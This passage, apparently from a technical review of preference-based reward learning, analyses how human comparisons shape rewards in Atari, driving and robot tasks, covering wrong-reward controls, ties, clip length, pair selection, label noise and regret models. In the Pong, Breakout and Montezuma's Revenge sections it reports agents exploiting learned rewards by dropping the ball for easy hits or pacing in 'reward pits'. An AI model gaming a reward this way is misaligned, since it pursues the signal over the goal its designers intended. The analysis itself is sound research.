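In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the true reward in existing datasets with zero or another constant. On many of the robot tasks, the agents did about as well as they had with the true reward, and sometimes better. Agents trained on recordings from experts did not need an informative reward.

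In the same study, the reward affected scores much more in one traffic task than in another. On a ring road, agents scored −42.5 with the true reward and −44.3 when every reward was zero. On a highway merge, they scored 160 with the true reward and only about 85 with either replacement. We therefore can't assume that driving tasks in general are or aren't sensitive to the reward, so each task has to be checked with its own recordings.

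Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assume the worst about situations missing from the recordings. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a restricted problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi) \le 0$$

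Here $\pi$ is the policy and $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is its expected return under $\tilde r$, the reward in the data, which may be wrong. The cost $c$ is 1 whenever the agent does something that never occurs in the recordings and 0 otherwise. The restriction therefore requires the agent to stay within recorded behaviour at every future step, not only the next one. The paper's term for this is "survival instinct". If every way of staying within the recordings is good behaviour, even a reversed reward does no harm.

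One example is a small grid that contains a key, which is the goal, and some lava. Recordings in which the agent touches the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm treats an early stop as the worst possible outcome because it has no information about what comes afterwards. The agent therefore learns to avoid the lava and go to the key, even if all rewards are zero, random or reversed, while an agent that only imitates the recordings fails.

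Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on two sets of simulated robot tasks. Wrong rewards often worked well when longer recordings were also better, or when the recordings came from experts. They worked less well when the recordings contained many different kinds of behaviour, because an agent could then stay within the recorded behaviour in many ways. IQL handled wrong rewards better than CQL, which failed almost completely with them on the two-legged walker.

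The driving experiments in Uni-RLHF have several of the features that make a reward unimportant. The drives all aim for a destination, a fifth of them come from an expert, and the algorithm was IQL. An agent might well have reached similar success rates with a reward of zero. The reward probably did matter on the left turn, where success rates ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, but much less in cut-in, where all three rates were between 0.80 and 0.85.

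The Atari experiments may be somewhat safer evidence, because CQL is more sensitive to poor rewards and Yuan and colleagues avoided recordings of expert play, where imitation alone would have been enough. The collapse in Breakout shows that a poor reward can ruin an agent there. In Enduro, however, agents scored between 189 and 197 points with all three rewards, so we can learn almost nothing about the quality of the labels from that game.

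### The missing control

The obvious check is to train agents on rewards that are zero, random or reversed, and report their scores next to the others. Li and colleagues recommend this for offline studies in general and turn the results into a measure of how much the recordings help:

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J^*$ is an estimate of the best achievable return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return among the agents trained on the three wrong rewards. The bias is infinite if the two are equal. Suppose the best possible success rate in cut-in is 0.95. If the worst of the three agents succeeded in 50% of its drives, the bias would be about 2, and the 0.80 success rate achieved with human labels would be a real improvement. If that agent succeeded in 80% of its drives, the bias would be above 6, and the human labels would have added nothing.

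Other results suggest that agents can be similar even when their learned rewards differ. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared several ways of fitting reward models on 12 offline robot tasks. The models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the agents trained on them performed about equally well. Metcalf and colleagues found that human and scripted labels could produce similar agents even when the labels didn't agree strongly with each other.

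Without this control, failures can also go unnoticed. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new offline datasets for robot tasks and used wrong rewards to check that the reward mattered. On these datasets, existing methods couldn't learn many of the tasks properly, even with a large number of comparisons. Good results on older datasets may therefore have made offline learning from comparisons look easier than it is.

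### Why can't we compare the games with the driving tasks?

With human labels, the normalised returns are 0.82 for Boxing, 0.42 for Breakout, 0.97 for Enduro and 1.03 for Q\*bert. The same ratios for the driving success rates are 0.87 for cruise, 1.32 for the left turn and 0.94 for cut-in. Learned rewards therefore seem to work better for driving, though this comparison may be misleading.

But any of the differences in set-up could have produced that pattern. The Atari reward models took images as input, while the driving models took precomputed numbers. The driving workers had a detailed procedure, while the Atari workers had a sentence or two of instructions and some practice. The algorithms also differed, and the robot results show that which kind of label looks better can depend on the algorithm.

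The measures don't have a common scale either. A fall in success rate from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the number of failed drives but gives a ratio of 0.95. Breakout scores can vary by a factor of ten between agents that all hit the ball most of the time. A weak baseline also inflates the ratio, and the highest ratio, 1.32 for the left turn, comes from the task on which the hand-written reward did worst.

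### Later use of the labels

Yuan and colleagues published their labels, and Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the ones for robot tasks in *DPR*. They replaced the usual reward model with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. It learns to tell moments in preferred clips from moments in rejected ones, so it scores moments directly and not only whole clips. Their agents generally did better than those trained with the original reward models, which suggests that the labels contained information those models had missed. However, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward works about as well as the true one on some of these robot datasets. The *DPR* experiments don't cover the games or the driving tasks.

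### What would a fair test look like?

A fair comparison would vary one thing at a time. Most of the necessary parts already exist in separate studies and could be combined as follows.

1. Choose about four games and four driving tasks, and record agents of similarly mixed ability in each. Then train agents on zero, random and reversed rewards, and keep only the tasks in which these agents do clearly worse than agents trained on the task reward. Shin and colleagues kept tasks in which uninformative rewards lost at least 20% of the range between the best and worst results.
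2. Fit every reward model twice, once to images and once to numbers such as the positions of objects. Numbers of this kind are available for Atari games as well as for simulated cars. If driving still looks easier when both kinds of task use images, the input isn't the explanation. The researchers should also hide the game's score from the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did.
3. Use the same workers, the same number of comparisons and the same viewing time per clip for all tasks. Tell half the workers only the goal and give the other half ranked rules. Add a script that applies the same rules, so that the results separate what people contribute from what the rules contribute.
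4. Collect several independent sets of labels for each task, because repeated training on one set can't show how much the results depend on who did the labelling.
5. Train agents offline with at least two algorithms, using the same ones for games and driving. Then test each reward model by relearning online, where the new agents can't rely on good recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) used this order on smaller tasks. It learned rewards from fixed data, trained agents online and counted how many of five runs pursued the wrong goal.
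6. Show the finished agents to people who labelled none of the clips, and ask which agent they prefer without telling them how it was trained. The share of comparisons that an agent wins against the agent trained on the task reward means the same thing in Pong as at a junction, which no score or success rate does.

The labelling would be affordable. Three groups of workers would label clips under each of the two kinds of instructions. With 2,000 comparisons per group for each of eight tasks, the total is 96,000. That would take 128 hours at the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari, although driving clips take a little longer to watch. Training would probably cost more, since every combination of label set, input and algorithm needs several runs. If success rates vary between runs by 0.03, as they did in Uni-RLHF, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about six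 runs per combination, twice as many as the study had.

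## Which features of a task make comparisons informative or hard to judge?

A comparison is most informative when one clip is visibly better and the reward model can't yet predict which. In games where points are rare, many pairs of clips show no difference that would make one better. Two clips of driving nearly always differ, but they are often hard to judge because the differences are too small to see or involve several aspects of the driving at once. Longer clips, extra questions and a careful choice of pairs can all help, although choosing pairs has worked less reliably than the theory behind it suggests.

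### Rare points and tied clips

An agent can play Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye for a long time without scoring, so scripted comparisons often end in ties between two clips with no points. If one clip in ten contains a point, 81% of random pairs (0.9 × 0.9) contain none.

Ties put a floor under the cross-entropy loss. The best possible prediction for a tied pair is 50%, and even that adds log 2, or 0.693, to the loss. A pair with a clear winner can add almost nothing. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below

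$$\text{floor} = t \log 2 \approx 0.693\,t$$

With 80% ties, for example, the floor is 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.55.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the loss with this floor in their nine Atari games. The loss was fairly close to the floor in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest. They argue that the reward models fitted their labels well, but even a poor model can come close to the floor in games with many ties. A model that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.693, which is only about 25% above a floor of 0.55.

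The model still learns from a tie, which pulls its predicted returns for the two clips together. Suppose one clip from Montezuma's Revenge shows the character climbing a ladder and the other shows it standing still. A tie trains the model to give both clips the same return, so the agent gets no extra reward just for climbing. But the model can't learn from the tie that this ladder leads to something valuable. If every pair tied, a reward of zero everywhere would fit the labels perfectly.

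*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that ties were fairly common in games where points are rare, but never made up a large majority of the data. Christiano and colleagues considered ties a significant source of information as long as they weren't too common. Their seven games didn't include Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where the problem of rare points is worst.

Exact ties are unlikely in driving, since two cars almost never cover exactly the same distance. But collisions can be as rare in ordinary driving as points are in Private Eye, so a random sample of clips may contain plenty of evidence about speed and very little about crashing.

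### How much better?

Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. If three clips are worth 10, 11 and 100 points, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 fit a script's answers just as well. Learning that 100 is much more than 11 requires pairs that show the size of the difference, such as a clip with five rewards of 11 that loses to a clip with a single reward of 100. Random sampling may rarely produce such pairs. In Seaquest, the labels did not show how much more the player earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies.

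People are less consistent when two clips are close in return, so their answers could in principle reveal more than a script's about the size of the difference, but only when that difference is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the 10% allowance for random answers, the chance of choosing the better clip is 94% for a return gap of 5 and 95% for a gap of 90, and no realistic number of answers would be enough to distinguish the two.

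In driving, designers often most need to know the size of each reward, for instance how much delay a lower risk of collision is worth. If one car is both faster and safer than the other, choosing between them doesn't show how people weigh speed against safety. Unless people also see pairs in which the faster car takes more risk, very different weights can fit the labels equally well, as they did in the Gran Turismo 7 study.

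Ignoring how much better one clip is than another can also be an advantage. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues got much better results from comparisons than from fitting the reward model to each clip's total reward, probably because those totals varied so widely in scale. When the size of the difference matters, researchers can use scaled comparisons, in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one clip, as in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

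### Scores that never stop changing

Enduro has the opposite problem to Private Eye. The player earns points continuously, at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point. A script that compares scores will then rank one clip higher, even though a person would call them a tie.

In Enduro, the learned reward correlated highly with the game's score and the agent played well, even though the reward model's loss was more than four times its floor, apparently the worst fit of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the model learned the important events, such as crashes that lose the player many points, but not the tiny differences between clips. Its errors on close pairs raised the loss but did little harm, since the clips in those pairs were nearly equal in value. The loss relative to its floor can therefore overstate a reward model's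 quality in a game with many ties and understate it in a game with continuous scoring.

Close pairs cause more harm when people label them, because people make mistakes on them. In a labelling experiment for *CLARIFY* (2025), a method for avoiding ambiguous pairs, people judged pairs of clips with different gaps in return. As the gap grew, they found more pairs clear and answered more accurately. Driving speed also varies continuously, so a simulator can always identify the faster car, even when the difference is too small for people to see.

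### Clip length

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful than shorter ones per clip, but much less helpful per frame. A longer clip gives the person more context and is more likely to contain something worth judging. If one short clip in ten shows a point being scored, doubling the clip length cuts the share of pairs in which neither clip shows one from 81% to about 66%. But the person still gives only one answer per pair, and the model has to infer which of twice as many moments explain it.

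Labeling time sets a practical lower limit on clip length. In early experiments, clips shorter than one or two seconds didn't take noticeably less time to label, probably because people need a moment to understand any scene. Christiano and colleagues estimate that comparing whole runs instead of clips would take about ten times as much human time per answer.

The best clip length depends on the game. Short clips of Q\*bert, for example, can be confusing. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned rewards for Q\*bert against the true score over 25 steps (the length of a labelled clip) and over 1,000 steps (about 67 seconds of play). Over 25 steps, the reward learned from people missed fine distinctions that the reward learned from scripted labels captured, such as whether the character had covered one block or two. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards matched the score well. Hero showed a similar pattern.

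This is what we would expect if the errors in short stretches are mostly random. A stretch of 1,000 steps contains 40 stretches of 25 steps, so independent errors would shrink about sixfold relative to the total, while a consistent error, such as always overrating one kind of move, wouldn't shrink.

### Different starting points

In the Atari studies, the two clips in a pair almost never start from the same situation. One Pong clip may begin with the ball about to pass the opponent, and the other with the agent badly out of position. The person comparing them has to separate how well the agent played from how lucky its starting position was. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret, though their agents still learned.

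A driving simulator can replay the same road with the same traffic and change only what the car does. The early driving studies often did this, which may be one reason they needed so few answers. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that people answer with little confidence both when two options are nearly identical and when they are completely different. Their model of human answers allows for both cases, and they tested their method on tasks that included tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. If the premise is right, a good pair of clips has the same setting and one noticeable difference.

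### More criteria to weigh

The number of answers needed also depends on how many features the reward has to balance. When the reward is a weighted sum of $n$ features, the best behaviour depends only on their relative weights, so there are $n - 1$ numbers to learn. Narrowing each number to a tenth of its range takes about 3.3 bits ($\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$), and one comparison provides at most one bit. A driving reward with four features therefore needs at least 10 answers to reach this precision, and one with ten features needs at least 30.

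In practice, each answer provides much less than one bit. In the four-feature driving task that Bıyık and Sadigh studied, learning to drive sensibly took about 70 answers, seven times this minimum. If the same ratio held for ten features, a person would need to answer about 200 questions. This estimate is rough because sensible driving may require some weights to be more precise than others.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan tried to get more from each pair in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. After choosing a clip, people also said which feature was most responsible for their choice. The reward had seven features:

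- distance from the centre of the lane
- distance from the edge of the road
- how well the car lined up with the road
- distance from other cars
- speed
- keeping to the right-hand lane
- not reversing

The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference between the clips. If $\Delta\phi_f$ is the difference between the clips on feature $f$ and $w_f$ is the weight on that feature, the chance of naming $f$ is

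$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f |\Delta\phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i |\Delta\phi_i|}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently people answer. The extra question helps most when one clip is better in every respect. Suppose clip A beats clip B by 2 on speed and by 3 on distance from the other car, and let $\beta$ be 1.

| Weights (speed, distance) | Chance of choosing A | Chance of naming distance |
|---|---|---|
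| 0.8, 0.2 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 92% | 62% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 94% | 88% |

Nearly everyone chooses A, so we can learn almost nothing about a person's weights from their choice, but we can learn a lot from the reason they give. If the three sets of weights were equally likely at first, their probabilities become 15%, 35% and 50% once the person names distance as the reason.

In a pilot with a few people, comparisons were also more consistent with feature questions than without them. Estimated consistency rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which means that for two clips whose returns differ by 0.5, people would choose the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. The questions may not explain the whole increase, because the program also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and these are probably easier to compare.

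Basu and colleagues then had ten people answer 20 questions of each type and choose between the resulting drives in ten new situations. People chose the drive learned with feature questions 74% of the time. However, that method collected two answers per pair and the other only one, and the study matched the number of pairs but not the time people spent.

The researchers also simulated people who could say "I don't know" when asked for a reason. For one set of true weights, skipping unclear questions raised the probability the program assigned to those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. The probability fell to 0.003 when the program also accounted for possible skips while choosing pairs, apparently because this more accurate model of the person worked badly with the rule for choosing pairs.

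Questions about features only work if people can name the features. They suit driving, where engineers have already listed the features, but not the Atari reward models, which learn their own from pixels.

### Crowded scenes

Traffic also makes comparisons harder, because people have to watch each additional road user. Tian and Goel asked five people to judge the realism of 500 pairs of simulated traffic scenes against their own driving experience.

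| Road users in the scene | Seconds per judgement | Judgements per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 735 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 367 |
| 40 | 29.4 | 122 |
| 80 | 42.1 | 86 |

Judging time grew roughly in proportion to the number of road users, at about half to three-quarters of a second each. The 0.7 seconds for a single road user is surprisingly low, because Tian and Goel's model generates eight seconds of traffic and nobody can watch two clips of that length so quickly. People may have judged drawings of the paths, or timing may have started only after they had watched the clips, so the increase is more informative than the exact times.

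Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need 633 days to label all the comparisons in their experiments. If they mean 24-hour days, the labelling would take more than five years at eight hours a day. They describe the study as limited by time, but even if their estimate is several times too high, it would explain why they used recordings of real drives instead of labellers.

Crowded scenes also make each answer less informative. If a person rejects a scene with 80 road users, the label doesn't show whether the problem was a pedestrian walking into a car or a bus stopping for no reason. Asking people to judge one car at a time would avoid this, but it would miss problems in how road users react to each other.

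### Which pairs should people see?

People can label only a tiny fraction of an agent's experience, so it seems wasteful to choose clips at random. The 2017 Atari study instead picked the pairs on which copies of the reward model disagreed most, a method called disagreement sampling. A related method, entropy sampling, picks pairs for which the average prediction is closest to 50%. Information gain is the most principled of the three:

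$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

$H$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second term is high when the answer would be close to a coin toss even if the person's preferences were known exactly. The table shows how the methods score three pairs.

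| Chance of choosing the left clip, according to three copies | Entropy of the average | Spread of the predictions | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 points | 0 bits |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 1 bit | 33 points | 0.35 bits |
| 95%, 90%, 85% | 0.47 bits | 4 points | 0.01 bits |

Entropy sampling scores the first two pairs equally, although only the second would resolve a disagreement. Disagreement sampling and information gain both select the second pair.

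The experiments don't favour disagreement sampling as clearly. It did worse than random choice on some tasks in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement in Atari and slowed updates to the reward model. One possible reason is that the copies of the reward model disagree most about strange situations that don't matter for good play.

Yuan and colleagues had better results in Uni-RLHF, where they collected 100 human labels with each method for two simulated robots. For disagreement and entropy sampling, they started with 20 random pairs and chose 40 more in each of two rounds. On the scale below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

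| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 46.95 | 64.43 | 62.69 |
| Hopping robot | 42.75 | 63.28 | 44.53 |

Disagreement sampling performed best on both tasks. On the hopping robot, entropy sampling was hardly better than random choice, which is consistent with its inability to separate real disagreement from comparisons where either option is about equally likely to be preferred.

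The maze result is doubtful, though. The scores for random and entropy sampling also appear, identical to two decimal places, in the study's main results for the same maze, where they belong to two learning algorithms, CQL and IQL. If someone copied them into the wrong table, the difference between them has nothing to do with how the pairs were chosen. The hopping result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from three training runs on a single set of labels per method.

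### Why the most informative question can be the hardest

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the person's favourite. The robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a perfect judge's answer would rule out half the possibilities. But a real person can't see the difference between those speeds.

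Asking about 2 and 8 metres per second would also divide the range at 5, assuming that people prefer whichever speed is closer to their favourite. Most people could answer this easily. The easier question is no less informative, so a good selection rule should rank it higher.

The early driving studies used a rule called volume removal, which looks for pairs where either answer would rule out as many sets of weights as possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule gives its highest possible score to two identical clips. For a pair, the score is

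$$1 - (p_{\text{left}}^2 + p_{\text{right}}^2)$$

where $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the average chances of each answer. With identical clips, everyone answers at random, both chances are 0.5 and the score is 0.5, the maximum. A pair where half the possible weights clearly favour the left clip and half clearly favour the right one gets the same score. The first question teaches nothing, while the second provides a full bit. Information gain gives them 0 and 1.

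Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for pairs, which usually gets stuck before it reaches the solution that scores best but is useless. The pairs it finds can still be very hard to judge. In their simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people working with a real robot arm found its questions easier. The two methods took about the same amount of computation.

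They also have the program stop when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify the effort of answering it, which can be measured by, for example, the time it takes. If effort is proportional to time, a traffic scene that takes 42 seconds to judge has to provide 60 times as much information as one that takes 0.7 seconds.

Selecting pairs by information gain accounts for difficulty only to the extent that the model of the person does. The usual model treats a pair as hard when the two returns are close. It doesn't include other causes of difficulty, such as a crowded scene or a Q\*bert clip that ends too soon, so this method can still select pairs that people find confusing.

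### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods select clips directly for visible differences. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) first keeps pairs of clips in which a robot arm moves a lot, then chooses those in which it moves in different directions. It also encourages the agent to explore places similar to those in clips people preferred. Across six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, the full method succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 54% for the algorithm it extended. Choosing pairs this way also helped without the exploration method.

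Scripts provided all the labels in these simulations, so the improvement can't have come from making the pairs easier for people to judge. Pairs with a lot of distinct movement were probably more informative, perhaps because a robot arm that hardly moves reveals little about the task. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, performance dropped sharply, so if these pairs also led people to make fewer mistakes, that could help further.

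*CLARIFY* did test its choice of pairs with people, who gave 100 labels per run on a simulated walking robot. They found its pairs clearer than those chosen by OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement, and labelled them more accurately. This is more direct evidence that a program can select pairs that people find easier to judge, though it comes from only one fairly simple task.

In research on language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with a method that picks uncertain examples, using the same number of labels for both. Random selection was a strong competitor. The study suggests that the selection method may matter less when a capable model already produces varied and relevant examples. The result may not carry over to Atari, because a game-playing agent that starts from random play is not yet capable.

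The closest recent evidence on Atari is that OPRIDE outscored four other methods. But OPRIDE changes more than how pairs are chosen for comparison, and its Atari scores don't show how much of the lead comes from that choice.

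## When do people's choices teach a goal different from the task's own score?

People's choices teach a different goal when they consistently contradict the score, for example by always favouring the clip in which the paddle hits the ball. Occasional slips usually do less harm because they don't favour any particular behaviour. People who want exactly what the score rewards can also contradict it, because they consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends, while a script that compares clips by score counts only the points within them.

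### Slips and consistent disagreement

Suppose clip A has a higher task score than clip B and people clearly prefer it, but they press the wrong key 10% of the time. A reward model that fits their answers predicts a 90% chance that they choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means A's predicted return exceeds B's by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The gap would be larger without the mistakes, but the model ranks A higher either way. If most people instead prefer B for a reason the score ignores, the model ranks B higher, and more labels only make it more certain of that ranking.

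Kharyal and colleagues derive a similar result for learning from ratings. With noisy ratings, their method in effect fits the average rating each clip would get, so it learns the right order unless the errors are lopsided enough to give a worse clip a higher average than a better one.

In Atari, errors at the contractors' rate of 5% to 10% seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most other games. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by repeating their earlier set-up (6,800 labels and demonstrations, but no automatic comparisons) and replacing the people with a script that answered wrongly at various fixed rates. The script otherwise followed the game's score, which isolated the effect of the errors.

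Ties may help explain the harm in Montezuma's Revenge. If 80% of the pairs there are ties, and an error on a tied pair names a winner, then a 10% error rate gives 544 ties a false winner and 136 of the 1,360 clear pairs the wrong one. Of the 1,904 labels that name a winner, 36% are wrong.

Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished contractors' mistakes from deliberate disagreements with the task's score. If they counted every answer that contradicted the score as an error, the contractors' true error rate was below 5% to 10%, and some of the "errors" were consistent preferences, which random errors can't reproduce.

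Occasional mistakes in the labels can also hurt learning. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button using scripted labels. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. The Atari reward models allowed for 10% random answers, but Cao and colleagues' formula does not, which may explain some of the difference.

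Their own method starts from an existing rough reward, such as the distance between the gripper and the button, and uses comparisons only to fit a correction. With a distance-based starting reward, the success rate was 99% when 10% of the comparison labels were wrong and 46% when 15% were wrong. The starting reward gives the agent some sensible guidance that wrong labels can't erase, though that guidance was no longer enough at the 15% error rate.

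### What the contractors taught in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the rewards learned from people against the true scores and found that the two did not match in three games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hits than points. An agent can therefore gain learned reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the game then restarts with an easy hit. The contractors surely didn't want this, but they were comparing clips of 1.7 seconds. A hit is often the only good thing to see in such a short clip, and no single clip shows that hits are worthless if the agent deliberately loses the point.

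In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching a key and −1 for dying, and an inexperienced agent reaches the key in one attempt out of 20 and dies in the rest. Its average reward per attempt is then 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, while standing still gives 0. Without the penalty, the average is 0.05, so an attempt is worth making.

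Disliking deaths is reasonable, since a good player avoids them too, but comparisons convey poorly how much a death matters relative to getting the key. A contractor shown a death and an uneventful clip will choose the uneventful one, and that choice doesn't show that they would accept 19 deaths for one key.

### When does shaping by people help?

These contractors were in effect doing reward shaping. Shaping helped the 2017 agent in Enduro, where it learned from people's preference for any progress towards passing a car. Ibarz and colleagues think shaping also explains why human labels beat scripted ones in Beamrider.

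The researchers had expected shaping to help most in the exploration games, where people could point the agent in promising directions. The labels show that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But these preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless.

An agent can get stuck in a loop when people reward progress without equally penalizing its reversal. Suppose they prefer walking towards a ladder to standing still, but see walking away as no worse than standing still. The reward model might then give 1 for approaching and 0 for retreating, so the agent can walk back and forth forever, earning 1 on each approach. Potential shaping prevents this by subtracting on the retreat whatever reward it added on the approach. People don't balance rewards this way when they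 judge separate pairs of short clips.

In Enduro, an agent has much less incentive to get stuck in the loop. Progress towards a car leads directly to passing it, people also favor the pass itself, and another car is already ahead. An agent that follows the shaped reward therefore keeps driving well. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching a key can take many steps that look like detours, so a preference for one direction can easily lead the agent to a dead end.

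Online training offers some protection, because people can see the agent pacing in front of the ladder and start choosing against that behavior. This evidently wasn't enough in Montezuma's Revenge, where people kept providing new labels throughout training.

### Choosing the clip with the lower return

Recent studies with robots show that people sometimes contradict the task reward even when they can see it. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated arm opening a window, 400 comparisons in all. Each clip's total task reward appeared above the video to help with doubtful pairs, and the volunteers were supposed to avoid ties. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower reward. Cao and colleagues explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often people chose against the score.

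The agents learned faster and succeeded more often with a starting reward than without one. But success here means opening the window, so the test doesn't show whether the agents learned the smoother movements the volunteers liked.

Participants in the user study by Kharyal and colleagues often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, perhaps partly because of the instructions they received. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, the researchers told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and that staying near the target was better than touching it several times. Clips with the same return can differ in both of these ways.

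Participants also chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels, and could add a lower level if they saw something worse than anything before. A clip that earned a 3 early on might have earned a 4 later. Still, agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse on the task reward than agents trained on simulated ratings, so the disagreements can't have changed the goal much.

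### Adding up rewards or judging decisions?

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare the sums of reward in two clips. An alternative is that they compare regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest return an agent can still collect from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest it can still collect after doing $a$ there. Then

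$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}$$

If nothing in the task depends on chance, a clip's regret is the best possible return from its start, minus both the reward collected during the clip and the best possible return from its end.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the drive. These values come from a task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026). The van starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible return is 45. In clip A, it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination.

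| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Return within the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible return afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of being chosen, by summed reward | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 1% | 99% |

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two clips that have the same return of −2, although one involves much worse decisions. The summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, whereas the regret model predicts that they will favour the one with better decisions.

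Human data support the regret model, at least on small tasks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and that reward functions fitted with it led to better behaviour. The paper leaves tests with deep neural networks to later work. One obstacle is that the program must re-estimate $V^*$ whenever the reward model changes, which takes a lot of computation in a game like Breakout.

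Some of the Atari results read differently if people judge clips by regret. In Enduro, a person who prefers a clip where the player closes in on a car but hasn't yet passed it will disagree with a script that counts points. But a good driver would close in, so this person may have the same goal as the one the script scores and be looking further ahead. Some apparent shaping is therefore neither a mistake nor a different goal. The Atari contractors were told to judge only the outcomes visible in the clip, which pushes people towards judging by summed reward, but they evidently didn't always follow that instruction.

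If people choose by regret but the reward model is trained as if they were adding up rewards, it learns each action's regret with the sign reversed, because regret also adds up moment by moment. The best action gets 0 and any other gets less. An agent that maximises these values in the same task still behaves well. However, comparisons between equally long clips don't fix where zero lies. The agent can then gain by never arriving if the values for good driving come out slightly positive, or by ending the drive sooner if they come out slightly negative.

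When chance is involved, a bad decision can lead to a good result, as when a car runs a red light and happens to meet no traffic. A model based on regret penalizes that decision, but a model based on how much the car's prospects improved during the clip does not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the second model as a third model of choice, which matches regret only when nothing depends on chance.

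### What do people believe the car can do?

The regret model still assumes that people imagine perfect driving after the clip ends. If a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland, the cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But someone who expects the car to wobble will prefer the inland road, even if both clips end safely. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore propose replacing $V^*$ and $Q^*$ with the returns a person expects, given how they think the agent will act.

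They tested whether such beliefs affect choices using clips from CARLA, a city driving simulator. One group first saw a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking safely. Another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same path for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and left less room for error.

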